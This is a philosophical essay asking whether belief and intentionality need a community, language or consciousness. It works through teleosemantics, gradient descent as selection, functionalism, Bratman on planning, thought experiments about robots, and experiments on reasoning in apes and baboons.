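Dennett concludes that nothing has original intentionality. He adds that if two accounts of what a state is for are equally well supported, there is no deeper fact about which is right. Neither conclusion follows from his robot story alone. In Neander's terminology, intentionality is derived only if it comes from other intentionality, and natural selection has no beliefs or aims from which ours could derive. Dennett admits that this is a difference between us and the robot, whose engineer thought about its purpose.

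The difference matters less if we ask whether a system's content would change if people changed their minds but the system stayed the same. The drinks machine's content would change. Dennett says that when the machine accepts its first balboa in Panama, it is right if the new owner chose it to collect balboas, but its state means nothing if the machine arrived there by mistake. If the rover's engineers decided that they had wanted salt all along, however, the rover's map would still steer its wheels because doing so led to ice. The engineers caused the rover to have this standard, but the standard no longer depends on what they think.

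People can also acquire standards that someone else arranged. Shea describes a child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile. The parent provides the feedback, but the child's states about smiling are still the child's own. Learned functions can even conflict with the purposes of whatever produced the learner. A rat will learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, although this does nothing for its survival.

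*Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces a language model's purposes back to the training algorithm, then to the people who wrote it, and then to evolution, but argues that a theory of meaning need not require this ancestry. That seems right. Still, many machines derive their content from people. A record in a database, for example, means what its programmer intends, whatever the programmer's own history.

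### Yellow butterflies

John Haugeland argues in "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) that biology can't supply the right kind of standard, no matter who arranged the history. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, quotes his example of an insect-eating bird. The bird evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not, and it avoids the yellow ones. Suppose a healthy bird rejects one of the rare yellow butterflies that are harmless. Haugeland sees no grounds for saying the bird took it to be poisonous. He thinks the bird's response can mean only "yellow", because that is what normally triggers it.

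Neander's theory implies this, and she would not regard it as an objection. On Millikan's theory, the bird does make a mistake, because avoiding yellow butterflies helped its ancestors only when the butterflies were poisonous. Toribio agrees, and compares the bird to someone who falls because an optical illusion makes her see ten steps outside her house instead of twelve. Her eyes are working properly, but they still misrepresent the steps. Shea's account also allows a properly working detector to misrepresent. If missing a predator is much worse than running from nothing, selection may favour a detector that often gives false alarms, and each false alarm is a misrepresentation.

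But the bird is not to blame for its mistake. Toribio contrasts it with Joe, a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, yet says that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask Joe for his reasons, and he should have known better. Toribio thinks no existing theory of biological functions explains this kind of responsibility. Shea says that stronger norms, about what one ought to do, may come with language or social life. Brandom could therefore accept everything teleosemantics says about the bird and still claim that only a community makes someone like Joe possible.

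Haugeland would not accept that either. He thinks social norms cannot explain how everyone could be wrong about an animal or a star, as they could not be about the right way to greet someone, which is whatever people take it to be. Brandom made the same objection to Kripke's appeal to a community, but it is unclear whether his own account of scorekeeping avoids it.

According to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, Haugeland's solution involves two skills, recognizing things and telling when several results cannot all be right. Suppose someone sees what looks like a deer in the distance, then walks closer and sees a cow. The two sightings conflict only if she holds that deer do not turn into cows. If she does, several close looks at the cow can outweigh the first sighting. She must also be committed to the standard that deer do not turn into cows. If she gave it up whenever her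 sightings conflicted, nothing could show that one of them was wrong.

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland makes such standards impossible to correct. If all cats turned out to be robots, he would have to say that there had never been any cats, though it is more natural to say that we had been wrong about what cats are. This is a good objection to his account of the standards, but it does not affect his point about the deer.

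That point doesn't obviously require a second person. When the rover simply replaced "ice" with "gravel", it did not treat the two entries as incompatible, since nothing in its map ruled out the ice having turned into gravel. The more careful rover imagined earlier, which went back to check other sites and tested its vapour sensor, came much closer to what Haugeland describes. He could still deny that it was *committed* to anything, since it may have checked its sensor only because checking had led to more ice in the past.

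### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Teleosemantic theories apply to trained machines only if training can provide functions. Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent, which measures a network's error with a number called the loss and then changes each weight *w*, the strength of a connection, by the rule

new *w* = *w* − *η* × (slope of the loss at *w*),

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has a single weight, by which it multiplies its input. It should answer 6 when the input is 2, but its weight is 1, so it answers 2. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16, and its slope is −16. With *η* = 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8. The network then answers 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76.

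Natural selection would need several networks with different weights, of which the better ones survived. Gradient descent works on a single network and calculates how to change it. For this reason, a commenter on *optimisation selective versus predictive* doubts that gradient descent is selective at all. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues that the random weights with which a large network begins supply the variation, since training strengthens the useful patterns among them and weakens the others.

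*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that gradient descent is a form of cumulative selection. It grants that the changes gradient descent makes are not random, but compares the process to selective breeding. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likewise calls training artificial selection, and holds that training gives a pattern of weights the function of reducing the loss.

Gradient descent is not quite like breeding, because a breeder chooses among animals that already exist, but nobody tried any alternative to the weight of 1.8. A single step of gradient descent therefore does not select anything in the ordinary sense of the word. Some philosophers use the word more broadly. Justin Garson thinks that a process can create functions if it retains some things and not others, even if nothing reproduces. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*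 discusses his theory.

Shea's account does not depend on this question. It requires only that feedback about past outcomes explain why the system behaves as it does now, and the network's weight is 1.8 because its earlier answer was too low. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) follows Shea in using a model's training to determine what counts as success.

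It can be harder to say what a network has been trained to do. Suppose the people who label its training pictures call many of the foxes "dog". The network will then reduce its loss by calling those foxes dogs, so its function may be to match the labels, and calling a fox a dog may not be a mistake. For similar reasons, a network trained only on text may represent facts about text. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* draws this conclusion about the lists of numbers that some models use for words.

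*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that selection can give a state content only if something else in the system already uses that state, and that teleosemantics does not explain how this user came to exist. The theory is therefore incomplete as an account of how representation began. But in a trained network and in the rover, engineers built whatever uses the state, so we know where it came from.

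### What the rover's map said

The rover is an easier case than most neural networks, because it learned by trial and error, which involves real variation.

On Shea's account, collecting ice is one of the agent's task functions because it can reach ice from different starting points and around different boulders, and because its past successes explain why it drives as it does. Its map helps to explain how it succeeds, since neighbouring entries correspond to neighbouring patches of ground, and when an entry is in a certain state, ice is more likely at that place. The entry for the ground behind the ridge therefore incorrectly represented ice there.

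Millikan's theory gives nearly the same result, because the steering system, which uses the entry, needed ice that the rover could collect. Neander's theory, if we extend it from perception to the map, also implies that the entry represents ice, even though the sensor detects vapour. The rover came to respond to vapour because this was a way of responding to ice. Ice affects the sensor by giving off vapour, whereas a fly's food value has no effect on a frog's eye. The two theories disagree only about cases such as ice too hard to scoop, where the entry would be mistaken on Millikan's theory but correct on Neander's.

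Like Dretske's later theory, the theories of Shea, Millikan and Neander imply that the rover was wrong about the ice. This counts against Brandom's claim that every standard of correctness depends on creatures that treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect. But the rover is more like Toribio's bird than like Joe, because it overlooked no reasons that it should have considered. The frog's signal can also be false, and few people would call it a belief. Whether the rover's map entry is a belief depends on what else the rover can do with it.

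## Is the right functional role enough for belief and intention?

The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room cools because somebody built it to. If sunlight warms the strip in a freezing room, it is natural to say the thermostat has the temperature wrong. So it may represent the temperature, and even misrepresent it, yet few people would say it *believes* anything. The strip only switches the boiler on or off. A woman who believes the room is cold may shut a window, fetch a jumper or worry about the pipes, depending on what else she believes and wants.

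Functionalists think that this difference in use is what separates a belief from a mere signal. On their view, a state is a belief because of its typical causes, its effects and its links to other states. Pain is the usual example: burns and blows cause it, and it causes groaning and avoidance. Beliefs are harder to define, because no belief has characteristic behaviour of its own. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, and someone who wants to stay dry will take one only if she thinks it might rain. Functionalists therefore define the two states together, roughly as follows:

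*There are states x and y such that the sight of rain usually causes x, the memory of wet clothes usually causes y, and x and y together usually cause taking an umbrella.*

This definition doesn't use the words "belief" or "desire". A serious definition would have to include everything people ordinarily know about how beliefs and desires work, and it would mention other people only if belief, as we ordinarily understand it, depends on them.

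### The facts about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including how he moves, what light reaches his eyes and what has happened to him, but don't yet know what he believes, wants or means. Lewis argues that Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever best fits a set of common-sense principles about people. He relies mainly on two of these principles.

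The first, Rationalization, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Suppose that getting wet is 10 units bad for Karl and carrying an umbrella is 2 units bad. If his degree of belief in rain is 0.7, the expected badness of leaving the umbrella behind is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so he should take it. If it is 0.1, the expected badness is only 1, and he should leave it. But Karl's taking the umbrella does not show that he expects rain. He might think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. If getting wet is 50 units bad for him, the expected badness of leaving the umbrella behind is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is also more than 2.

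The second principle, Charity, helps by requiring us to interpret Karl as believing roughly what we would have believed with his evidence, and wanting roughly what we would have wanted in his place. If he has been looking at a clear sky, we should not attribute to him a 0.7 degree of belief in rain.

Lewis describes a "mighty knower" who works all this out, but only to dramatize the question of how the physical facts settle the mental ones. Karl would have the same beliefs even if nobody ever interpreted him. *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, by Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, gives the example of a three-year-old who hears his father talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction and realizes that his father has beliefs about it that the child could not express. The child is surely right, but he could not be if people's beliefs depended on what their interpreters could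 say. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* similarly points out that a creature with eyes like a bee's could have beliefs about ultraviolet colours that we cannot see.

Karl does not need a language either. Donald Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true, but Lewis prefers to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as just more behaviour. Other people become relevant when we ask what Karl's words mean. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl must want to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and must expect the people he talks with to do the same. A creature that never spoke would have no words to interpret, but it could still have beliefs.

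Brandom could object that Charity tells us to credit Karl with the beliefs he *ought* to have, and that this "ought" is ours. Lewis admits this. But we use that standard to pick out which of Karl's states are beliefs, and Karl need not follow it or answer to anyone for breaking it.

Fodor and Lepore doubt that we need the standard. They imagine "shmeliefs", which work exactly like beliefs except that nothing in the concept requires most of them to be true. A creature with shmeliefs would still have states that are about things.

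### Beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, explains belief in terms of dispositions instead of typical causes. For example, suppose Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. He is disposed to look there if he wants a beer, to feel surprised if he finds none, and to conclude that there is something in the fridge. For Schwitzgebel, having the belief is simply having enough of these dispositions, just as being hot-tempered is being apt to get angry easily, cool down slowly and so on. Some are dispositions to behave, some to have conscious experiences, and some to enter other mental states, such as a new belief or desire.

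The account allows for in-between cases. If Joe knows that the fridge is full of Budweiser but does not realize that Budweiser is beer, he has some of the dispositions of someone who believes there is beer in the fridge and lacks others. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know what Joe would do, feel and infer, there is no further question about what he really believes. Many philosophers disagree, because they identify the belief with a stored representation that *causes* the dispositions. Moore and Botterill (2023) criticize the account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*.

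Several of Joe's dispositions involve other people, such as offering a guest a beer. But no single disposition is necessary, so a hermit or a creature without language could lack the social ones and still have enough of the rest. The purposes of an interpreter describing Joe affect only how many dispositions are enough, not which ones he has.

### Patterns that nobody has noticed

Dennett thinks a pattern can be real even if nobody notices it, though his theory might seem more dependent on observers because it explains belief by the success of a way of predicting things. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) uses the example of a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Anyone can transmit the picture by sending one bit for each dot. If the dots form neat stripes except for nine misprints, it takes fewer bits to describe the stripes and list the misprints. Ten bits are enough to give the position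 of each misprint, so the total is 90 bits plus a short description of the stripes. For Dennett, a pattern exists if some description is shorter than the full list of dots, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

He applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. In principle, the grid could contain a working computer that plays chess against itself. One design for such a computer, which could also reproduce itself, would need about 10 trillion cells, enough to fill a screen three kilometres across. An observer could predict what would happen next by calculating every cell. An observer who guessed that the computer was playing chess could instead just look for White's best move, a shortcut that would exist even if nobody ever guessed.

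More than one scheme may predict an agent's behavior well. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have a scheme for predicting a woman named Ella. Both do well overall, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Even if Brown is right about that, Jones may predict other things better, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about whose scheme is correct. Fodor would look for such a fact in Ella's brain. Adding a community would not obviously settle the matter, since half its members might agree with Brown and half with Jones.

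### Inference without conversation

Brandom explains content by inference, which raises the question of whether inferences within one creature could give its states content. The solitary engineer described earlier matched a vine to a pit and a branch to the vine, and expected the branch to reach across the pit. Two of its states together produced a third. This pattern of inference is part of what makes the states about sameness of length, but it cannot be all of it, because states about weight would combine in the same way. If one stone weighs the same as a second, and the second weighs the same as a third, the first weighs the same as the third. The engineer's states concern length rather than weight because stretching a vine produces them and they lead the engineer to lay branches across gaps.

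In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines adding senses and skills to a thermostat. He points out that each addition gives a state more ways to follow from other states and more ways to serve as a premise. The state's content becomes more specific as these links multiply, and none of them has to involve another thinker.

Brandom would say that these are inferences the engineer *does* make, whereas content depends on the ones it *should* make. Lewis has a partial answer, since his principles favour interpretations on which a creature mostly reasons well. The engineer's inference is good because the branch will reach if both matches hold. A conversation partner could point out the engineer's bad inferences, but they would be bad even without one.

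### Sticking to a plan

Intentions seem to involve more than beliefs and desires. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the American philosopher Michael Bratman (1992) intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is incomplete, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. The afternoon limousine would do, except that he is also planning to meet an old friend then, so he chooses between a taxi and a bus. His intention has three features:

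- Consistency: it has to fit with his other plans and with what he believes.
- Means-end coherence: he has to fill in the necessary steps in time.
- Stability: he does not normally reopen the question without a reason.

Stability can make it reasonable for a person to carry out a plan he would have dropped if he had reconsidered. Suppose he is on his way to the theatre when he learns of a string quartet concert that he would slightly prefer. If he reconsidered, he would change his mind, but reconsidering takes time and may upset his other plans. When these drawbacks outweigh the gain, he does better to continue to the theatre.

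Bratman says we need intentions because we have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate with one another and with ourselves at other times. His wife can meet his plane only if his plans are fairly stable, but a castaway who wants a hut before winter also has to coordinate her own plans. If she plans to use her only long branch as a roof beam and also to burn it, one of her plans will fail even though she has let nobody down. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes Bratman's requirements as demands of practical rationality, so someone who ignores them is incompetent at working out what to do.

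It is harder to say why the norms of planning are *demands* and not just good habits. Niko Kolodny and Joseph Raz suspect that such demands are a myth, and Kolodny has written of "psychic tidiness". Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, replies that the usefulness of planning does not fully explain the norms' force in each case. He adds that agents who meet them satisfy some of the conditions for governing themselves, both at a time and over time. Neither side appeals to a community. But Bratman also asks whether a planning agent would still endorse the norms after reflecting on them. A simple machine could keep its plans consistent without being capable of such reflection, so it would conform to the norms without following them.

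### Dispositions to make mistakes

People are disposed to make mistakes as well as to get things right. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19, yet she may still mean addition by "plus". This is a problem for any theory that uses a person's dispositions to explain what she means.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, replies with the example of a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state is the state of having 6099241494 stored in register 17. If that state lacked its usual effects in one defective calculator, we would still say that the number was in register 17, because the state plays that role in calculators of this kind. Likewise, a state may have unusual effects in one person and still be the belief that it normally is in human beings.

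Members of a kind need not form a community. Calculators are a kind, but they don't correct one another. Lewis allows that if people's brains differed enough, Karl's kind might contain only Karl and the ways he might have been. But he holds that a state can't *usually* fail to play its role.

Schwitzgebel would ask how far the woman's error spreads. If Joe keeps quiet about his beer because speaking would set off a bomb, he still believes the beer is there and would act on that belief once the bomb was gone. Similarly, the woman might push two heaps of 19 marbles together, count 38, and be puzzled by her earlier answer. Her error would then be confined to written sums. But if she also paid 28 coins to settle two 19-coin bills, and nothing ever struck her as wrong, it would be much less clear that she meant addition.

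Neither reply rules out a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long for anyone to read. Lewis later proposed that the correct interpretation favours more natural properties, meaning the kind that physics reveals. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* reports the objection that most of what we think about is not natural in this sense. Tea, for example, matters to tea drinkers but not to physicists. Dennett could say that we describe what the woman does more briefly if we treat it as addition and her errors as noise. But a stray dot in a printed pattern of stripes is only an exception to the pattern, and it counts as a *mistake* only if something settles what the printer was supposed to do. Functionalists can explain why some states are false beliefs, but to explain faulty reasoning they probably also need to appeal to a purpose, which learning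 or natural selection could supply.

### Anderson's robot

Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, describes a robot that is supposed to have everything functionalists require but no conscious experience. John has spent the family fortune on the robot, Robby, which mines a medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. When the market for C1 collapses, John discovers that Robby's C1 detectors happen to respond to a valuable solvent, C2, on another planet, and moves the robot there. Robby now reports 4 kilograms of C1 half a metre down when there are 40 pounds of C2 fifty feet down.

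John fixes this with two cheap translation devices. One changes "C1" to "C2" and corrects the numbers in sentences going to Robby's voice box. The other changes "C2" back to "C1" in sentences coming from the microphones. Everyone hears Robby say that it loves mining C2, but its central system still produces and receives sentences about C1.

Whether Robby wants C1 or C2 seems to depend on whether the devices are parts of Robby or obstacles between Robby and the world, and Anderson thinks that functionalists can only answer this arbitrarily. He compares Robby with a neighbour, Sally, who is kidnapped and tricked in the same way. She thinks she is raising flowers, but she is really mining C2 for her kidnapper. It would be outrageous to say that she now wants to mine C2. Anderson concludes that Robby's words mean whatever it suits John to have them mean, while Sally's thoughts have a definite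 content because she is a being whose interests matter morally. He thinks her interests matter because she is conscious.

A functionalist should ask what Robby would do on discovering the trick. Sally would scream that she had been wronged. If Robby would stop digging, object that the world needed medicine and ask to go back, then its dispositions favour C1 just as hers favour flowers. If it would carry on as before, the two cases differ functionally, so we should expect to judge them differently. John could remove the devices without changing how the central system reasons, which is a good reason to treat them like a pair of human interpreters. The boundary between an agent and its devices may be vague in other cases, but that is no reason to doubt the agent's beliefs, just as we don't doubt a man's beliefs because the boundary between him and his hearing aid is vague.

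Anderson has a stronger case against functionalists who look only at behaviour. He quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's claim that intentional states "supervene on behavior", meaning that two creatures that behave the same way must have the same intentional states. A functionalist who accepts this but considers only what Robby says and digs up on the new planet will conclude that it wants C2. Such a functionalist also has trouble with Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table.

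Even if Anderson is right, a thinker does not need a community. He counts dogs as beings whose interests matter, and a stray that nobody cared about would qualify too.

### Does aboutness need consciousness?

John Searle holds that a state can really be about something only if it is conscious or could become so. Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality*, who hold similar views, argue that what it is like to have an experience settles what the world must be like for the experience to be accurate. A man who sees a red ball on the grass, for example, can know that his experience presents a red ball without studying what caused the experience.

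Part of the appeal of bringing in consciousness is that it might rule out unwanted interpretations. W. V. O. Quine argued that a speaker's behaviour could fit both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" as translations of the word "gavagai". A woman thinking about a rabbit seems to know that she isn't thinking about its parts. But she may not know this from what the thought feels like, since it is hard to say how the two thoughts would feel different.

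Functionalists can also point out that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge even while he is asleep. Searle can answer that the belief could become conscious. But something has to make it about beer while Joe sleeps, and his dispositions are an obvious candidate. Other philosophers, such as Michael Tye, reverse the explanation and hold that experiences feel as they do because of what they represent.

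In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel takes a position in between. Suppose someone secretly moves the pills that a nursing robot fetches every day. The robot goes to the usual drawer, announces that the pills are supposed to be there and starts to search. Schwitzgebel says the robot has a *belief\**, which is like a belief but need not involve conscious experience. Without consciousness, the robot would be at best an in-between case of a believer, because we want to know what people silently think and feel as well as what they will do. He expects people will soon drop the asterisk and just call it a belief.

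This compromise plausibly describes what we care about when we talk about belief, but it does not show that aboutness itself needs consciousness. The dispute over consciousness is separate from Brandom's over social norms. A conscious creature that had always been alone could meet Searle's condition, while a society of unconscious machines that talk to each other could not.

### One map, two uses

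The lone rover's map entry for the ground behind the ridge meets some conditions for belief better than others. The table also includes Bratman's conditions for intention.

| Condition | The rover |
|---|---|
| The state's usual causes include what it is about | Yes, ice usually causes the entry by giving off vapour |
| The state follows from other states and leads to more | A little, since vapour *above* the ridge changed the entry for the ground *behind* it |
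| The state can serve different goals | Hardly, since the rover is only after ice |
| Beliefs and desires give a shorter way to predict what it does | Yes, over many drives |
| It makes plans, fills in the steps and keeps to them | Unclear |
| It is conscious | Nothing suggests that it is |

We could test whether the rover had an intention by letting a faint trace of vapour drift in from the other side when the rover is halfway round the ridge. A rover that always turns towards the strongest trace has no plan. A rover would meet Bratman's three conditions if it kept going unless the new trace was much stronger, saved enough power for the way back, and rejected detours that would use up that power.

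Dennett would credit the rover with a few simple beliefs, since he thinks there is "no magic moment" between a thermostat and a person. Schwitzgebel would consider it an in-between case at best. The rover would have a stronger claim to beliefs if it had a second goal. Suppose it slips on ice when carrying a load, and has learned to avoid ice until it has unloaded. The same map entry would then lead it to drive to a place when empty and avoid that place when loaded. Because the entry would no longer amount to an instruction to drive there, it would work much more like a belief that the place has ice.

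## What do animals show about belief without language?

A chimpanzee can use what it knows about a fig tree to find food or to avoid a rival, so it comes closer than the rover to meeting the condition that one state should serve different goals. But chimpanzees make no claims and never ask each other for reasons. If they still have beliefs, then belief does not require what Brandom calls discursive practice, and we cannot deny that a machine has beliefs just because it does not take part in such practice, though it might lack them for some other reason.

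### The silent cup

Call (2004), in *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes*, gave bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans a choice between two cups, one containing food. In some trials the experimenter shook only the empty cup, which made no noise. The apes as a group then chose the other cup, though they had neither seen nor heard the food. They seemed to reason that food would have rattled, so the shaken cup was empty and the food was in the other.

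Call's control tests counted against the explanations that the apes just liked noisy cups, disliked cups that stayed silent when shaken, or learned during the study which sounds led to food. But an ape could also get the food by avoiding the empty cup and taking whatever is left, without thinking about the second cup.

*Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Call tested whether apes merely avoid empty cups. The experimenter hid food in one of two cups behind a barrier, left a third cup untouched in view, and then removed one of the first two. If the removed cup was empty, the apes preferred the other cup of the pair to the third cup. If it contained the food, they had no preference. Apes that merely avoided empty cups would have had no preference in either case.

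*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) describes another experiment, in which nine chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo each guessed which of two cups held a piece of food. The experimenter then showed what was in the other cup, discarded that cup, and offered a visible piece half the size instead of the chosen cup. On average, the chimpanzees took the smaller piece in about 13% of trials if the discarded cup was empty, and in about 71% if it had held the food. In an earlier version, the smaller piece lay where the discarded cup had been, so the experimenter's actions might have drawn the animals to that spot. Jones and Call moved the piece elsewhere and had the experimenter pretend to take food out of the empty cups, and the effect became stronger.

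These results are hard to explain unless chimpanzees treat what is in one cup as bearing on what is in the other. They do not show that a chimpanzee deduces "A or B, not A, therefore B", because it may only become more confident about one cup when it sees that the other is empty.

### Baboons and four cups

A harder task uses two pairs of cups, with one piece of food in each pair. If one cup is empty, its partner must contain food, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues let baboons open one cup and then choose again from the remaining three. Four of the nine baboons passed the preliminary tests. After finding an empty cup, three of these four chose its partner more often than chance would predict.

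When the first cup contained food, the baboons should have switched to the other pair, but the same three chose at random. *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive "Or" Relations?* argues that they therefore failed to infer that if the first cup in a pair had food, the second was empty. Even their success after an empty cup may have a simpler explanation. Jones and Call point out that an animal that tends to search next to the place it has just searched will do better after an empty cup and worse after a full one.

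Jones and Call gave the four-cup task to 19 apes. One orangutan did well, changing pairs in about 8% of trials after an empty cup and 89% after finding food. She might have reasoned this out, or just followed the rule "switch if you win, stay if you lose". To test this, the researchers added trials in which both pieces of food went into the same pair, so that the rule would fail. With these trials mixed in, the apes no longer did better than chance on the original task, and the orangutan made some of the errors that the rule predicts. The changing procedure may have overwhelmed her, but the experiment gives no good evidence that apes can solve this problem by logic.

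Failing the task does not show that an animal lacks beliefs. Children aged two and a half to four show the same pattern as the baboons, and do not reliably switch after finding food until they are about five. Yet people still credit four-year-olds, who can talk, with beliefs about where the food is.

### The stone in the box

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, asked what chimpanzees do when new evidence conflicts with old. At a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, each animal received a clue that food was in one box, made a choice, received a clue in favour of another box and chose again. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence* (2025) gives the clues in the first two experiments:

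| Experiment | Weaker clue | Stronger clue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rattle when someone shakes the box | A view of the food through a glass pane |
| 2 | Traces of food behind the box | A rattle when someone shakes the box |

The researchers compared the animals' choices with a model of rational belief revision. We can illustrate the idea with invented numbers. Suppose that a chimpanzee begins with no idea which of two boxes, A or B, contains the food. A rattle from A is twice as likely if the food is in A, and a glimpse of food in B is ten times as likely if the food is in B. The odds in favour of A are then

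1 × 2 × 1/10 = 1/5,

or one to five, whichever clue comes first. A rational chimpanzee should therefore switch to B if it heard the rattle first, and stay with B if it saw the food first.

The chimpanzees mostly did this. Each experiment involved between 15 and 23 animals, and Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that they made the rational choice two or three times as often as the other one. They tended to stay with their first choice when the later clue was weaker, so they were not simply following the latest clue. In the second experiment they gave more weight to the rattle than to the visible traces, so they were not just trusting their eyes over their ears either.

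The chimpanzees could still have been ranking the clues and going to whichever box had the best one. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Live Science that an animal can revise a belief without thinking about the evidence for it (*Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*). In a third experiment, the researchers removed the box with the strongest evidence, and the chimpanzees chose the box with weak evidence over one with none. This shows that they had kept track of the weaker clue, but they could have done so by ranking the clues. In a fourth, the chimpanzees changed their minds more often when they heard a second piece of food drop into a box than when they heard the same rattle again. That may mean they combined independent pieces of evidence, but a box with two pieces of food is also a better prize.

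In the fifth and most telling experiment, a chimpanzee hears a box rattle and chooses it, and the experimenter then takes out a stone that could have made the noise. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes such a test with 22 chimpanzees. In control trials, the experimenter took out a leaf, which left the first clue intact. In a visual version, the chimpanzees saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple on it or a clear screen. The chimpanzees were much more likely to change boxes when the stone or the picture explained away the first clue. A difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

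The leaf condition makes it unlikely that the chimpanzees changed boxes just because they saw something other than the food they expected. Chimpanzees eat leaves but not stones, so the stone might still have put them off. That would not explain the visual version, though, in which neither screen was edible. They might have already learned that stones make noises, but the inference itself requires that knowledge. A simple link between rattling and food would not explain their behaviour, because they heard the same sort of rattle in both conditions. They seem to have connected the stone with the rattle they had heard before.

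It is less clear what form the chimpanzees' thoughts take. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition, said in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the results suggest complex awareness, but he remained agnostic about its content. The chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures. A picture of an apple inside a box can still misrepresent what is in the box, but it may not have the structure of the sentence "There is an apple in the box".

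### Inference without talk

Griffin thinks results like these fit Brandom's theory of content better than Brandom's own conclusions about animals do. Brandom says we grasp an inference by mastering it in practice, even if we can't state it. In *Brandom and the brutes*, Griffin argues that a creature that makes good inferences in practice therefore has contentful states, whether or not it can talk about them.

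Experienced human hunters are often very bad at explaining what they do, because skill in hunting differs from skill in giving reasons for it. Griffin thinks the same is true of his dog. Many beliefs about rabbits depend on inferences the dog cannot make. But to believe that a rabbit is in a certain place, it should not have to reason with "all" and "some" or work out what is necessarily true, which Griffin remarks many people would struggle to do.

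Griffin also denies that assertion requires sentences. When one child is hiding from another, a third can give her away by pointing. Brandom could reply that these children already speak, but Griffin thinks the gesture does not depend on an earlier sentence. He is also willing to count a dog's enthusiastic barking as an assertion.

His boldest suggestion is that animals may keep score on one another. He cites a study by James Gould, who trained honeybees to collect food from a platform in the middle of a lake. The bees danced when they returned to the hive, but no other bees came to the platform. When Gould towed it to the far shore, many other bees came in response to the dances. One interpretation is that the other bees knew where the lake was and did not believe there could be food in the middle of it. In Brandom's terms, they recognized what the dancers were committed to but did not accept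 it themselves.

The result has not held up well. In 2008, Margaret Wray and colleagues repeated the test and reported that bees did not reject dances for a feeder on a lake. Even if Gould had been right, the bees might have ignored directions to places where they had never found food, without attributing anything to the dancers. Griffin says that his argument does not depend on the bees, and points out that many social animals must track each other's rank. But rank is not a claim that one animal makes and another can challenge. Griffin admits that it isn't obvious how much of Brandom's scorekeeping would remain in a version of the theory without language.

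His case is therefore stronger against the language requirement than against Brandom's whole account of norms. If inference gives states their content, Brandom needs a further reason to deny that a chimpanzee's or a dog's inferences give its states content.

### Brandom's bright line

Brandom (2006), in *Intentionality as a Pragmatically Mediated Semantic Relation*, attributes to animals not just reflexes but *practical intentionality*, which is directedness towards things through skilful dealings with them. A predator stalking its prey looks, moves, checks the result and moves again until it succeeds. A builder putting up a house goes through the same kind of cycle. We cannot describe these activities properly without mentioning the prey or the builder's nails, because each step responds to how the last one changed the world.

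Brandom introduces practical intentionality as something sentient creatures have, but his definition requires only the cycle of feedback. A heat-seeking missile would satisfy it, as would the rover when it drives round a boulder. Practical intentionality therefore gives animals and machines a real connection with their surroundings, but it does not give them beliefs.

*Discursive* intentionality requires more. In the 2006 lecture, a system has it if we can understand the states that guide its behaviour only by taking them to have propositional content, such as the belief *that* the door is shut. Brandom assumes that the system must also be sensitive to which claims follow from or exclude others, and says that it shows this sensitivity in how it updates its beliefs. Neither condition mentions speech. A chimpanzee that gives up a box after seeing the stone seems to update in roughly the right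 way, so it would be a serious candidate for discursive intentionality on this definition.

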